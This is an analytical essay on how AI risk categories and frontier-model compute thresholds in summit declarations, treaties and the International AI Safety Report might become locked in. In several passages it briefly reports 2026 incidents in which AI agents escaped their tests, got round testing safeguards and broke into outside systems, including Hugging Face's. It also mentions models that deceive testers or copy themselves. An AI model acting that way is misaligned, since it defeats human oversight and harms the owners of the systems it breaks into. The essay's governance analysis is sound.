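# Locking today's AI risk categories and frontier-model definitions into international agreements

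## What would it mean for AI risk categories to be locked in?

An AI risk category is a named kind of harm that a law, treaty or policy requires governments or developers to assess or prevent, such as help with building a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. The categories that matter most in current diplomacy concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and especially frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available at a given time. The same few dangers recur in international texts: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct a system or shut it down.

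Most of these texts are not legally binding. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas trace the sequence from hundreds of ethics principles in the mid- and late 2010s, through recommendations by the OECD and UNESCO, to the declarations that governments issued at the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. The first binding texts came in 2024, with the EU's AI Act and a convention on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Proposals for further treaties have multiplied since. Any such treaty would need terms for what it covers, and the available terms date from the first few years of a fast-moving technology. The worry is that the treaty's duties would then not cover a danger that nobody had named in those years.

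### Scope and list

A rule on advanced AI has a scope, which determines the models or developers it covers, and a separate list of the harms that developers must look for.

Drafters of AI rules often decide which models the rules cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

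Suppose a treaty requires developers to test every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP for four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control. One laboratory uses a hundredth of that compute to train a small model on protein data, and the model turns out to design toxins better than any large one. The treaty covers biological weapons, but the model is below the compute threshold, so nobody is required to test it. A second laboratory trains a model with ten times the threshold compute and tests it thoroughly for all four risks, with reassuring results. Banks in thirty countries then build their trading systems on it. Every copy reacts the same way to a false rumour, and the banks all sell at once, causing a market crash. The treaty applied to this model but did not require testing for financial risks.

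The two cases need different fixes. Lowering the compute threshold would cover the protein model but not the banks. A treaty could cover the banks by adding financial instability to its list of risks, but keeping the threshold up to date would not be enough to cover cases like theirs.

Legal scholarship has mostly focused on scope. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a definition over-inclusive if it includes cases that need no regulation and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. He adds four more requirements: a legal definition should be precise, understandable, practicable (officials can apply it with little effort) and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. These requirements conflict. The existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" that Schuett surveyed were flexible, and some had lasted for decades, but they were also vague and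 far too broad. A compute threshold has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since anyone with the figures can apply it but progress in training methods can make it obsolete.

Schuett proposes that lawmakers stop defining AI and instead write rules for specific risks and the techniques, applications or capabilities that cause them. Such a law would be better targeted, but omissions from its list of risks would matter more. If the named risks also determine which systems the law covers, leaving out a risk can also exclude the systems that pose it.

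### Rules that rely on proxies

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before training starts, so drafters regulate something measurable that tends to go with danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for its risk, and training compute as a further step removed. Heim and Koessler still defend using compute, because more compute has generally meant more capability, developers can estimate the figure before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. They want regulators to use the threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, and to decide on precautions by other means. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the governor's request, reaches a similar view and cautions that thresholds in general "necessarily center what can be measured",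 whether or not the risk itself is measurable.

Problems arise when the proxy no longer matches the goal. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this "governance misspecification" and gives several older examples. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with a starting threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became steadily less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries. The Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, but its drafters wrote this as a ban on placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space on a path that was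 not, strictly, an orbit.

The second case is more relevant to lists. Its drafters had a broad aim but wrote down the form of the danger they could picture. Similarly, "CBRN" and "cyberattack" name the severe harms that people could foresee when they drew up the list, and stand for severe harm in general.

Compute shows how a reasonable proxy can become outdated within two years. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the large first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data, partly because later fine-tuning usually used around 1% as much compute. By January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* was using pre-training compute as its example of an outdated proxy, because reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, and the computing power a model uses while answering had both become more important. Heim and Koessler had expected regulators to update and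 supplement their thresholds, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act already counted later training.

### Why drafters miss things

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic account of the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to say what to change. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908, redesigning the car was easy, but predicting its effect on the air was impossible. Today the effects are plain, but the car is hard to change because so many other things depend on its current design.

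The dilemma applies to an AI treaty in two ways. States writing a list now are doing so while they still know little about AI's effects, and the treaty itself can become entrenched, as the car did, once enough people have arranged their work around it. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can find a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers quote the dilemma far more often than they engage with such remedies. Croy objects, with good reason, that making things correctable costs money, and that Collingridge wants people to spend it early, when they are least able to judge how much flexibility is worth buying.

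The historical record is less bleak than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. It attributes a large share of them to familiar mechanisms of harm. A new factory may use an unfamiliar process, for example, but regulators already understand what its smoke does. The hard cases involved newly discovered ways of causing harm, such as the finding in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. One of these cases closely resembles the trading model in the invented treaty. Rachel Carson showed in the early 1960s that certain organic chemicals build up in living things and do ecological damage. In the 1990s, when these chemicals had been notorious for thirty years, Theo Colborn and her colleagues found that some of them also disrupt hormones, at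 much lower concentrations.

Ignorance is only part of the explanation, because people can also miss harms they could have found. One reason can be the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where searching is easy, whatever the odds of finding anything there. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

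Some AI harms are easier to document than others. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) contrasts a dangerous answer, which a tester can copy and show to a colleague, with a slow change in a user's confidence or reliance on an assistant, which may leave nothing comparable to copy. An outside reviewer may find each individual reply appropriate. The paper rightly adds that difficulty in detecting a harm is not evidence that the harm is absent. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that companies and researchers neglect addiction and the loss of skills. It suggests that regulation and tangibility are two of the causes, because companies are likely to prioritize harms that could get them fined and harms that show up plainly in a text or an image. The paper leaves testing these suggestions to future work. If they are right, a legal list of risks would not only reflect what people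 can already measure but also give them an incentive to get better at measuring the same things.

### Three conditions for lock-in

A choice is locked in when it no longer fits but stays in force because changing it has become too difficult. An old or incomplete choice is not necessarily locked in. For a list of AI risks, or a definition of the models it applies to, lock-in requires three conditions together.

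Risk categories are locked in only if the text that sets them is hard to change. The American computer threshold was a poor rule, but officials were not stuck with it, because they could and did change the number. The California group wants legislators to keep the power to replace the metric as well as change its value. For a list of risk categories, the equivalent is the power to add a category, which matters more than the power to refine the tests for an existing one.

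Lock-in also requires institutions to have organised themselves around the text. Agencies hire chemists and security specialists, companies organise teams by risk category, and auditors sell tests for each. All of them then have reasons to keep the categories unchanged, and some people's careers depend on them. Before this happens, redrafting a list takes a few meetings.

Finally, an omitted risk must have no other route to attention. In the invented example, financial supervisors might well have powers over automated trading that don't depend on the AI treaty, in which case leaving markets out of the treaty would do limited damage. Another route is a residual clause, which extends a duty to risks that the list does not name. A third is the reporting of harmful incidents after release, which the California group recommends. That route is hard to keep open. The group wants reporting criteria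 broad enough to cover unforeseen dangers, but it also wants them to start out narrow, because reporting systems in other fields have been overwhelmed by irrelevant reports. It therefore recommends reviewing the criteria regularly and giving the agency authority to widen them.

If the first condition fails, a bad list is a temporary problem. If the second fails, few people base their decisions on the list. If the third fails, the list is merely incomplete.

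### From declaration to treaty

How hard a text is to change depends largely on its legal form.

| Kind of text | Example | Whom it binds | How the wording changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Nobody in law; signatories take on a political expectation | Governments write a new one at a later meeting |
| Voluntary code | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Companies that choose to sign | The sponsoring body revises it |
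| EU regulation | AI Act, 2024 | Companies that put covered models on the EU market | Parliament and member states pass an amending law; for some technical parts the European Commission can act alone, by a "delegated act" |
| Treaty | Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | States that ratify it | The states agree on an amendment and, as a rule, each accepts it separately |

The steps are less even than they look in a table. The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and companies that don't sign the code must show that they comply with the Act some other way. Treaties also vary. A framework convention sets general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid for AI, with a wide scope and, from the start, specific obligations on issues where states already agree. This is probably the most realistic design on offer,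 but states agree most readily on dangers they have already listed together. Those dangers would get the specific obligations, while any that emerged later would have to wait for a protocol.

Softer texts can also become hard to change without anyone voting for that. Negotiators like to reuse wording that governments have already accepted, since reopening it puts the agreement at risk. Researchers reuse official wording too. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), for example, takes its definition of frontier AI word for word from a 2023 British government paper. Copying can also spare companies duplicate work, which is why the California group advises legislators to harmonise transparency rules with those of other jurisdictions where appropriate. But copying a definition also copies its gaps, and every new text that uses it adds another body that would have to agree to a change.

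The figure of 10^26 FLOP is already partly locked in. An American executive order on AI set it in October 2023 as the point at which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but six months later *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper proposing new institutions to govern AI, still reported that the figure had "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny".

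## Which risks do summit declarations and treaties name?

The American executive order of October 2023 passed on both the figure of 10^26 FLOP and one of the first official versions of the short list of AI dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that evade human control. Since then governments have repeated the list, cut items from it, put them back, and once left it out. Nearly all the international texts that use the list are voluntary, and the main treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, does not contain it.

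### Where the list came from

In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which listed nine capabilities that developers should test for. They included cyber-offence, help with acquiring weapons, deception, persuasion, political strategy, and a model's ability to spread copies of itself.

Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed rules for the most capable models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They gave four examples of what such a model might do: help a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, spread persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, or evade human control by deceiving people. One of their main arguments for regulation was that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

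The list entered politics the same month, when seven American companies made voluntary promises to the Biden administration. The first was to "red-team" their models, meaning to attack them in search of dangerous behaviour. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the areas to test as misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". The companies also promised particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the effects of connecting models to tools, models that can copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias.

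Eight more companies joined in September on almost identical terms, which named the same hazards but covered more models. The July promises applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current best, which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Under the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a company had to test any model more powerful than its own previous best. The administration presumably widened the scope because a company behind the leaders could otherwise have signed without ever building a model that the promises covered.

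The executive order followed on 30 October. It defined a class of "dual-use foundation models" partly by what they might do, and gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The third is almost word for word from Anderljung and colleagues, but the order left out their remaining example, disinformation. The order introduced its examples with "such as", so other serious threats to security or public health could also count. But people soon treated the three as a set. By February 2024 the think tank IAPS (2024) was advising NIST, the American standards agency, that developers should have incident plans for CBRN, cyber and "model autonomy".

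On the same day as the order, the leaders of the G7 countries endorsed the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its list of risks is much longer. It asks organisations to look for CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities, dangers to health and safety (including interference with critical infrastructure), models that copy themselves or train other models, bias and invasions of privacy, and threats to democracy such as disinformation. The last item is an event that sets off a chain reaction and harms a whole city, community or field of activity. That would cover the previous section's example of thirty countries' banks all selling at once, whether or not anyone drafting the code foresaw automated trading.

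The American commitments and the Hiroshima code both say, in nearly the same words, that cyber capabilities can also help defenders, so it may be right to leave them in a system. This shared caveat is clearer evidence of copying than a shared concern about bioweapons, which several groups could have reached independently. The UK government's guide for companies, *Emerging processes frontier AI safety*, also borrowed six processes that leading developers had already promised in July. Within about six months, the vocabulary had passed from a few researchers and companies to the G7.

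### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at the first such summit. They warn of risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control". They are especially concerned about "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and about models that amplify disinformation. They also describe bias, privacy and the protection of human rights as important, but do not tie them to frontier AI.

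The declaration leaves both its list of risks and its scope open. The domains it names are examples, and the countries also agreed to keep identifying "AI safety risks of shared concern" as capabilities grow. This is weaker than a residual clause because it does not oblige them to extend the list. Their definition of frontier AI includes "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", provided it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. The toxin-designing protein model from the previous section would arguably qualify.

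Officials lost some of this openness when they summarised the text. In a press release, the UK government said that countries were particularly concerned about "cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation risks", leaving out the "such as". Few people who need to know what was agreed at a summit will read the full declaration, so the summary may well be the version that spreads.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders also endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which concerns cooperation on research and testing.

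In the ministerial statement, ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for "severe risks". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives their two examples. A model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating itself. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement.

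The statement's two examples are chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as cyberattack, which the countries had named at Bletchley. One possible reason is that ministers could cite existing treaties on chemical and biological weapons. In the copy of the statement from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the paragraph on weapons also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a UN Security Council resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. No comparable treaty bans offensive cyber tools, and many of the participating states have their own. This is a guess about motive, and it does not explain why nuclear weapons are missing, since the Security Council resolution covers them.

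The meaning of manipulation also changed between the two summits. At Bletchley, the concern was that people would use AI to deceive the public. The Seoul statement describes manipulation as a way a model might evade human oversight. A duty based on the Seoul wording would require tests of whether a model lies to its developers, but would have little to do with whether it can persuade voters or customers.

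Companies signed a separate text at Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu among the sixteen signatories, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that others joined by February 2025. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The commitments do not list specific hazards, and each company chooses which risks to set thresholds for, so it can add new dangers or ignore them. The text is narrower in scope than the Bletchley Declaration because it defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models and omits narrow systems, which Bletchley includes.

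### The list disappears and returns

Governments had planned to discuss the Seoul thresholds before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025, but the statement from that summit contains no thresholds. It is mostly about access to AI, sustainability, jobs and competition. Its signatories praise the earlier summits' work on safety and promise to address risks to "information integrity" (the reliability of what people read and see), but the statement does not name biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

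The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained, among other things, that the text did not deal adequately with national security. The names of the summits reflect a change of emphasis, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

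The list of risks that twenty-eight countries endorsed in 2023 was missing from the summit series' main text fifteen months later, which is good evidence that the categories had not already locked in. A host with other priorities could drop the list without any government repealing anything. Because declarations can change this easily, they give no assurance that anyone will keep working on a danger once it is named.

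The dangers returned to the diplomatic agenda after security incidents in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents escaped their tests and broke into outside computer systems. In September, 18 presidents and heads of government from 17 countries, three foreign ministers and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They describe the incidents in general terms, as systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access", and say that AI must remain under human control, but they do not list hazards. Their most ambitious request is for UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

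Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The call therefore postpones the choice of risk categories. Whoever decides which capabilities the proposed institution measures would be choosing those categories, and that decision would have to come before the institution could convene anyone.

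The same three risks reappeared on 9 November, when President Macron gathered governments and companies in Paris. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a particular focus on dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The declaration does not mention manipulation.

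The signatories of the Paris call changed within a day of publication. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations, while the Dutch version lists nine companies and nine countries, now including Britain and Japan. The wording also changed, more casually than a treaty's could hardly be expected to. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

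ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported the French presidency's claim that the declaration was the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. Sixteen companies had already made commitments in Seoul, so the declaration was less novel than this claim suggests, though this time governments and companies signed the same text. The American Treasury Secretary attended the meeting, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit.

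Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the Paris text as non-binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology-law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told the broadcaster that he had nothing against the text's content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. If he is right, omitting a risk from the text matters little, because the text does little to protect against the risks it names.

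The agreement could also contribute to lock-in without being law. The signatories agreed to develop common technical standards and evaluation tools, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standardised format, and build a shared public repository of them. If they do, testers in many countries will produce comparable results for cyber, CBRN and loss of control, and each further year of results will make those categories more useful to keep. Institutions would then be organising themselves around the text, which is the second condition for lock-in. The signatories promised to update the tools to "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", but they did not promise to review the categories.

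The provisions on incidents are broader. Signatories recognise the value of sharing information about serious cyber and AI control incidents "and other material precursor signals of serious harm". This phrase is the closest the summit texts come to a catch-all clause. It could allow governments to learn of a new kind of harm that nobody had designed a test for, but only if someone recognised the early signs as serious and chose to report them.

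### What stayed and what dropped out

The table compares the recurring risks because the wording varies between texts. It counts a danger only where a text presents it as a serious risk or as something to test for.

| Text | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation or disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
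| US company commitments, July 2023 | Yes, and radiological | Yes | Self-copying models | No |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Yes, as part of CBRN | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Yes, as part of CBRN | Yes | Self-copying models | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Biotechnology" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Only as a way to evade oversight |
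| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | No | No | Information integrity |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | Recent break-ins | Yes | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Yes, as part of CBRN | Yes | Yes | No |

Loss of control has the steadiest record, although it was the most speculative item in 2023. It was also the vaguest, since "control" can refer to a model copying itself, deceiving its testers or simply doing something its developers did not intend. That vagueness has let governments apply it to events that nobody had described in detail beforehand. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems in July, and that the UN's scientific panel on AI called this one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of a path to losing human control. A broad category can therefore partly serve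 as a catch-all clause, but it also gives a company less idea of what it has to test.

Manipulation was one of the four original examples and remained in the G7 and Bletchley texts. It then largely disappeared from diplomacy, even though the EU kept harmful manipulation among the four risks in its Code of Practice. An international agreement based on the Paris Call would start with one risk category fewer than the EU uses.

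Later texts seem to have copied the Hiroshima code's items that name a weapon or technique more often than those that describe the size and spread of the damage. No later text in the table lists the code's chain-reaction item, which would have covered a market crash, as something to test for. The Paris Call mentions "cascading systemic risks", but only as a reason for setting up rapid alerts. An agreement could define a severe risk by its consequences, as the Hiroshima code did with chain reactions, so that it depends less on guessing the cause.

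The summits have deliberately left out military uses of AI from the beginning. The Paris summit statement of 2025 applies only to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", according to the version in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Governments know that armed forces use AI, but they could not or did not want to agree on military uses at the summits, so better foresight or drafting would not have put them on the list.

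### A treaty without a hazard list

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, with the United States, Britain and the EU among the first to sign. Signing does not yet bind them. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members, to enter into force.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a human-rights treaty, negotiated separately from the summit texts. Its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's: a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that may influence its surroundings. The definition has no compute threshold and doesn't mention general-purpose or frontier models, so it covers both software that sorts job applications and the largest language models.

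States that ratify the convention must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must account for the severity and likelihood of harm, continue throughout a system's life, and include testing before first use where appropriate. Each state must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention does not list CBRN weapons, cyberattack or loss of control.

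The convention does not exclude a new danger merely because nobody had named it in 2024. It would cover the toxin-designing protein model, because its definition has no compute threshold and includes the model, and because poison threatens the right to life. The market crash is harder to cover because a government would have to show how a financial collapse affects human rights or democracy. That is possible, but bank supervisors don't usually have to prove it.

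The convention is broad, but its duties are vague. A state can satisfy it with existing laws, and two states could do so with very different amounts of testing. For private companies, governments may apply the convention's own obligations or choose other appropriate measures. The convention does not cover national defence. It also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception matters because the recent break-ins by AI agents happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. To apply the convention to them, a government would have to argue that breaking into somebody else's computers falls under the exception, which it probably could.

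The convention would be hard to change because every party must accept an amendment, but it contains no list of hazards. The voluntary texts do list hazards, and governments can rewrite or ignore them at the next meeting. The lock-in that critics fear is therefore mostly a future possibility at the international level. It would take a new treaty that gave the summits' terms the convention's legal force.

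### The UN calendar

Governments have several chances in the next few months to move toward such a treaty. The UN General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, intended to build political support for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update. The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley will be in Geneva in June.

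In September, five days after the Call for Control, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He suggested two models: the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, for setting technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration by Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network, urging the General Assembly to start negotiations.

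Verification is the part of this proposal most likely to produce a fixed list of risks, because inspectors need to know what to look for and a state accused of a violation will want to know which rule it allegedly broke. Nuclear inspectors can count and weigh material, but AI inspectors would need agreed tests and pass marks. So far, the countries and companies behind the Paris Call have promised to develop common tests mainly for cyber, CBRN and loss of control.

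*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr set out a plan for the Geneva summit. They want middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's member states to agree on clear international red lines, limits that no developer may cross. They also suggest that these countries make access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements, including testing before release and independent audits. That would give the requirements force even if the United States and China stayed out. Negotiators can't set a red line without specifying what it forbids, so they would have to choose their risk categories by June 2027 or settle for something vaguer.

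Singapore's minister would begin with scientific cooperation on comparable testing methods and on reporting incidents across borders. States could start exchanging incident reports before agreeing on a list of risks, and would then learn from the reports which dangers the old lists had missed.

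## How have the International AI Safety Report's categories changed?

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to a shared scientific list of AI risks, so negotiators who want a ready-made list are likely to look there first. The governments at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned it in 2023 as a common account of the evidence on general-purpose AI, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Some thirty countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. The list may be slightly less shared than it was, since the United States had an adviser on the panel in January 2025 but is not among the nominating countries listed in the 2026 edition.

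The International AI Safety Report can change its risk categories without ratification by any state, so its successive editions give a fair idea of how quickly experts' categories change when no legal text fixes them. An interim edition came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025.

The simplest comparison is between the headings in each edition's chapter on risks. Headings are a rough measure, because writers can discuss a danger under a heading that does not name it, but they are probably what a treaty drafter would borrow from the report.

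### Thirteen headings, then eight

The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), sorted thirteen risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, that come from wide use of the technology. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), kept the three groups and all thirteen risks. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), kept the groups but reduced the number of risks to eight.

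| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | Same | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Manipulation | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Cyberattack | Cyber offence | Same | Cyberattacks |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
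| Unreliable systems | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Bias | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | No section |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Same | Same |
| Jobs | Labour market risks | Same | Labour market impacts |
| Gap between countries | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | No section |
| Market concentration | Market concentration and single points of failure | Same | No section |
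| Environment | Risks to the environment | Same | No section |
| Privacy | Risks to privacy | Same | No section |
| Copyright | Copyright infringement | Same | No section |
| Human autonomy | No section | No section | Risks to human autonomy |
| **Number of sections** | **13** | **13** | **8** |

The first revision, after eight months, neither added nor removed any risks. It reworded five headings and replaced a section on "cross-cutting risk factors" with one on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Neither section covers a separate kind of harm. The second revision, thirteen months later, removed six risks and added one. Fourteen risks have had their own section in at least one edition, and seven have had one in all three.

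Some of the rewording would matter in a legal text. "Dual use science" means research that can help or harm people, and a court could read it to include almost any science. "Biological and chemical attacks" is easier to test for but covers much less. A duty limited to such attacks would not cover a model that helped somebody build a radiological device. No edition has a section on nuclear or radiological weapons, although diplomats usually include them in summit texts under the term "CBRN".

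The headings for fake content and manipulation, by contrast, became broader. The 2026 wording no longer limits manipulation to public opinion, so it could include a chatbot's influence on one person's decisions. That is closer to the EU's idea of harmful manipulation than to the disinformation campaigns that worried governments at Bletchley.

Every edition of the report has covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and manipulation. The early summit texts and the EU's Code of Practice name the same dangers. Only other risks have been added or removed between editions, which is some evidence that the short diplomatic list has a stable core. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because every edition has also covered fake content, unreliable systems and effects on jobs, which governments rarely include when they list severe dangers.

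### Why six risks lost their sections

The six sections that disappeared had filled about 38 of the 87 pages that the January 2025 edition gave to individual risks, going by its table of contents. They included the longest of the thirteen, an eleven-page section on the environment.

In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio explains why the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" after "extensive consultation". He defines these as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and he thinks careful analysis is especially valuable there because uncertainty is high. He also wanted to complement the work of other bodies, including the UN's new scientific panel on AI. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition had a broader scope, which included topics such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

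These reasons do not include weaker evidence for the six risks. In the interim edition, Bengio gave biased decisions, privacy violations, scams and fake media as examples of harm that general-purpose AI can cause. He wrote that hacking, biological attacks and loss of control were risks that "could emerge", and noted that researchers disputed how likely they were. By 2026, the report had sections on all of these except bias and privacy. The change was editorial, and the writers present it that way.

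Editors may reasonably prefer subjects on which readers most need help. Treaty drafters, however, must decide where states should have duties, and a well-documented harm may need a duty as much as an uncertain one. A treaty that copied the 2026 report's eight headings would be limited by a decision about how to divide work between two reports.

The stated criterion also does not fully explain the selection. The footnote does not mention market concentration or the gap between countries. India's technology minister, in his foreword to the same edition, still lists "concentration of power" among the subjects it reviews, but the table of contents has no such section. There is a good case for treating concentration as a frontier risk, since very few organisations can afford to train the largest models.

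The 2025 heading that covered concentration also included "single points of failure", which describes the first section's hypothetical market crash, where many banks relied on one model. A treaty using the January 2025 headings would have a category for the crash, while one using the 2026 headings would have to put it under reliability, even though the model might have been working as its developers intended.

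The sources are also partly circular. To justify their focus, Bengio and colleagues cite the Bletchley Declaration's passage on the particular risks of frontier AI, including misuse, control and cybersecurity. But the governments at Bletchley had asked for the report to learn what the risks were. If negotiators later cite the report as scientific support for the summits' list, they will partly be citing their own earlier text. The 2026 report does go beyond the declaration, with sections on labour markets and human autonomy, which the declaration does not include among its frontier dangers.

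### The evidence changed faster than the names

The January 2025 edition was out of date before it appeared. The writers finished it on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than any earlier model's in programming and scientific reasoning. The model also did well on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio said he had until recently thought was out of reach. He added a note reminding readers that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments.

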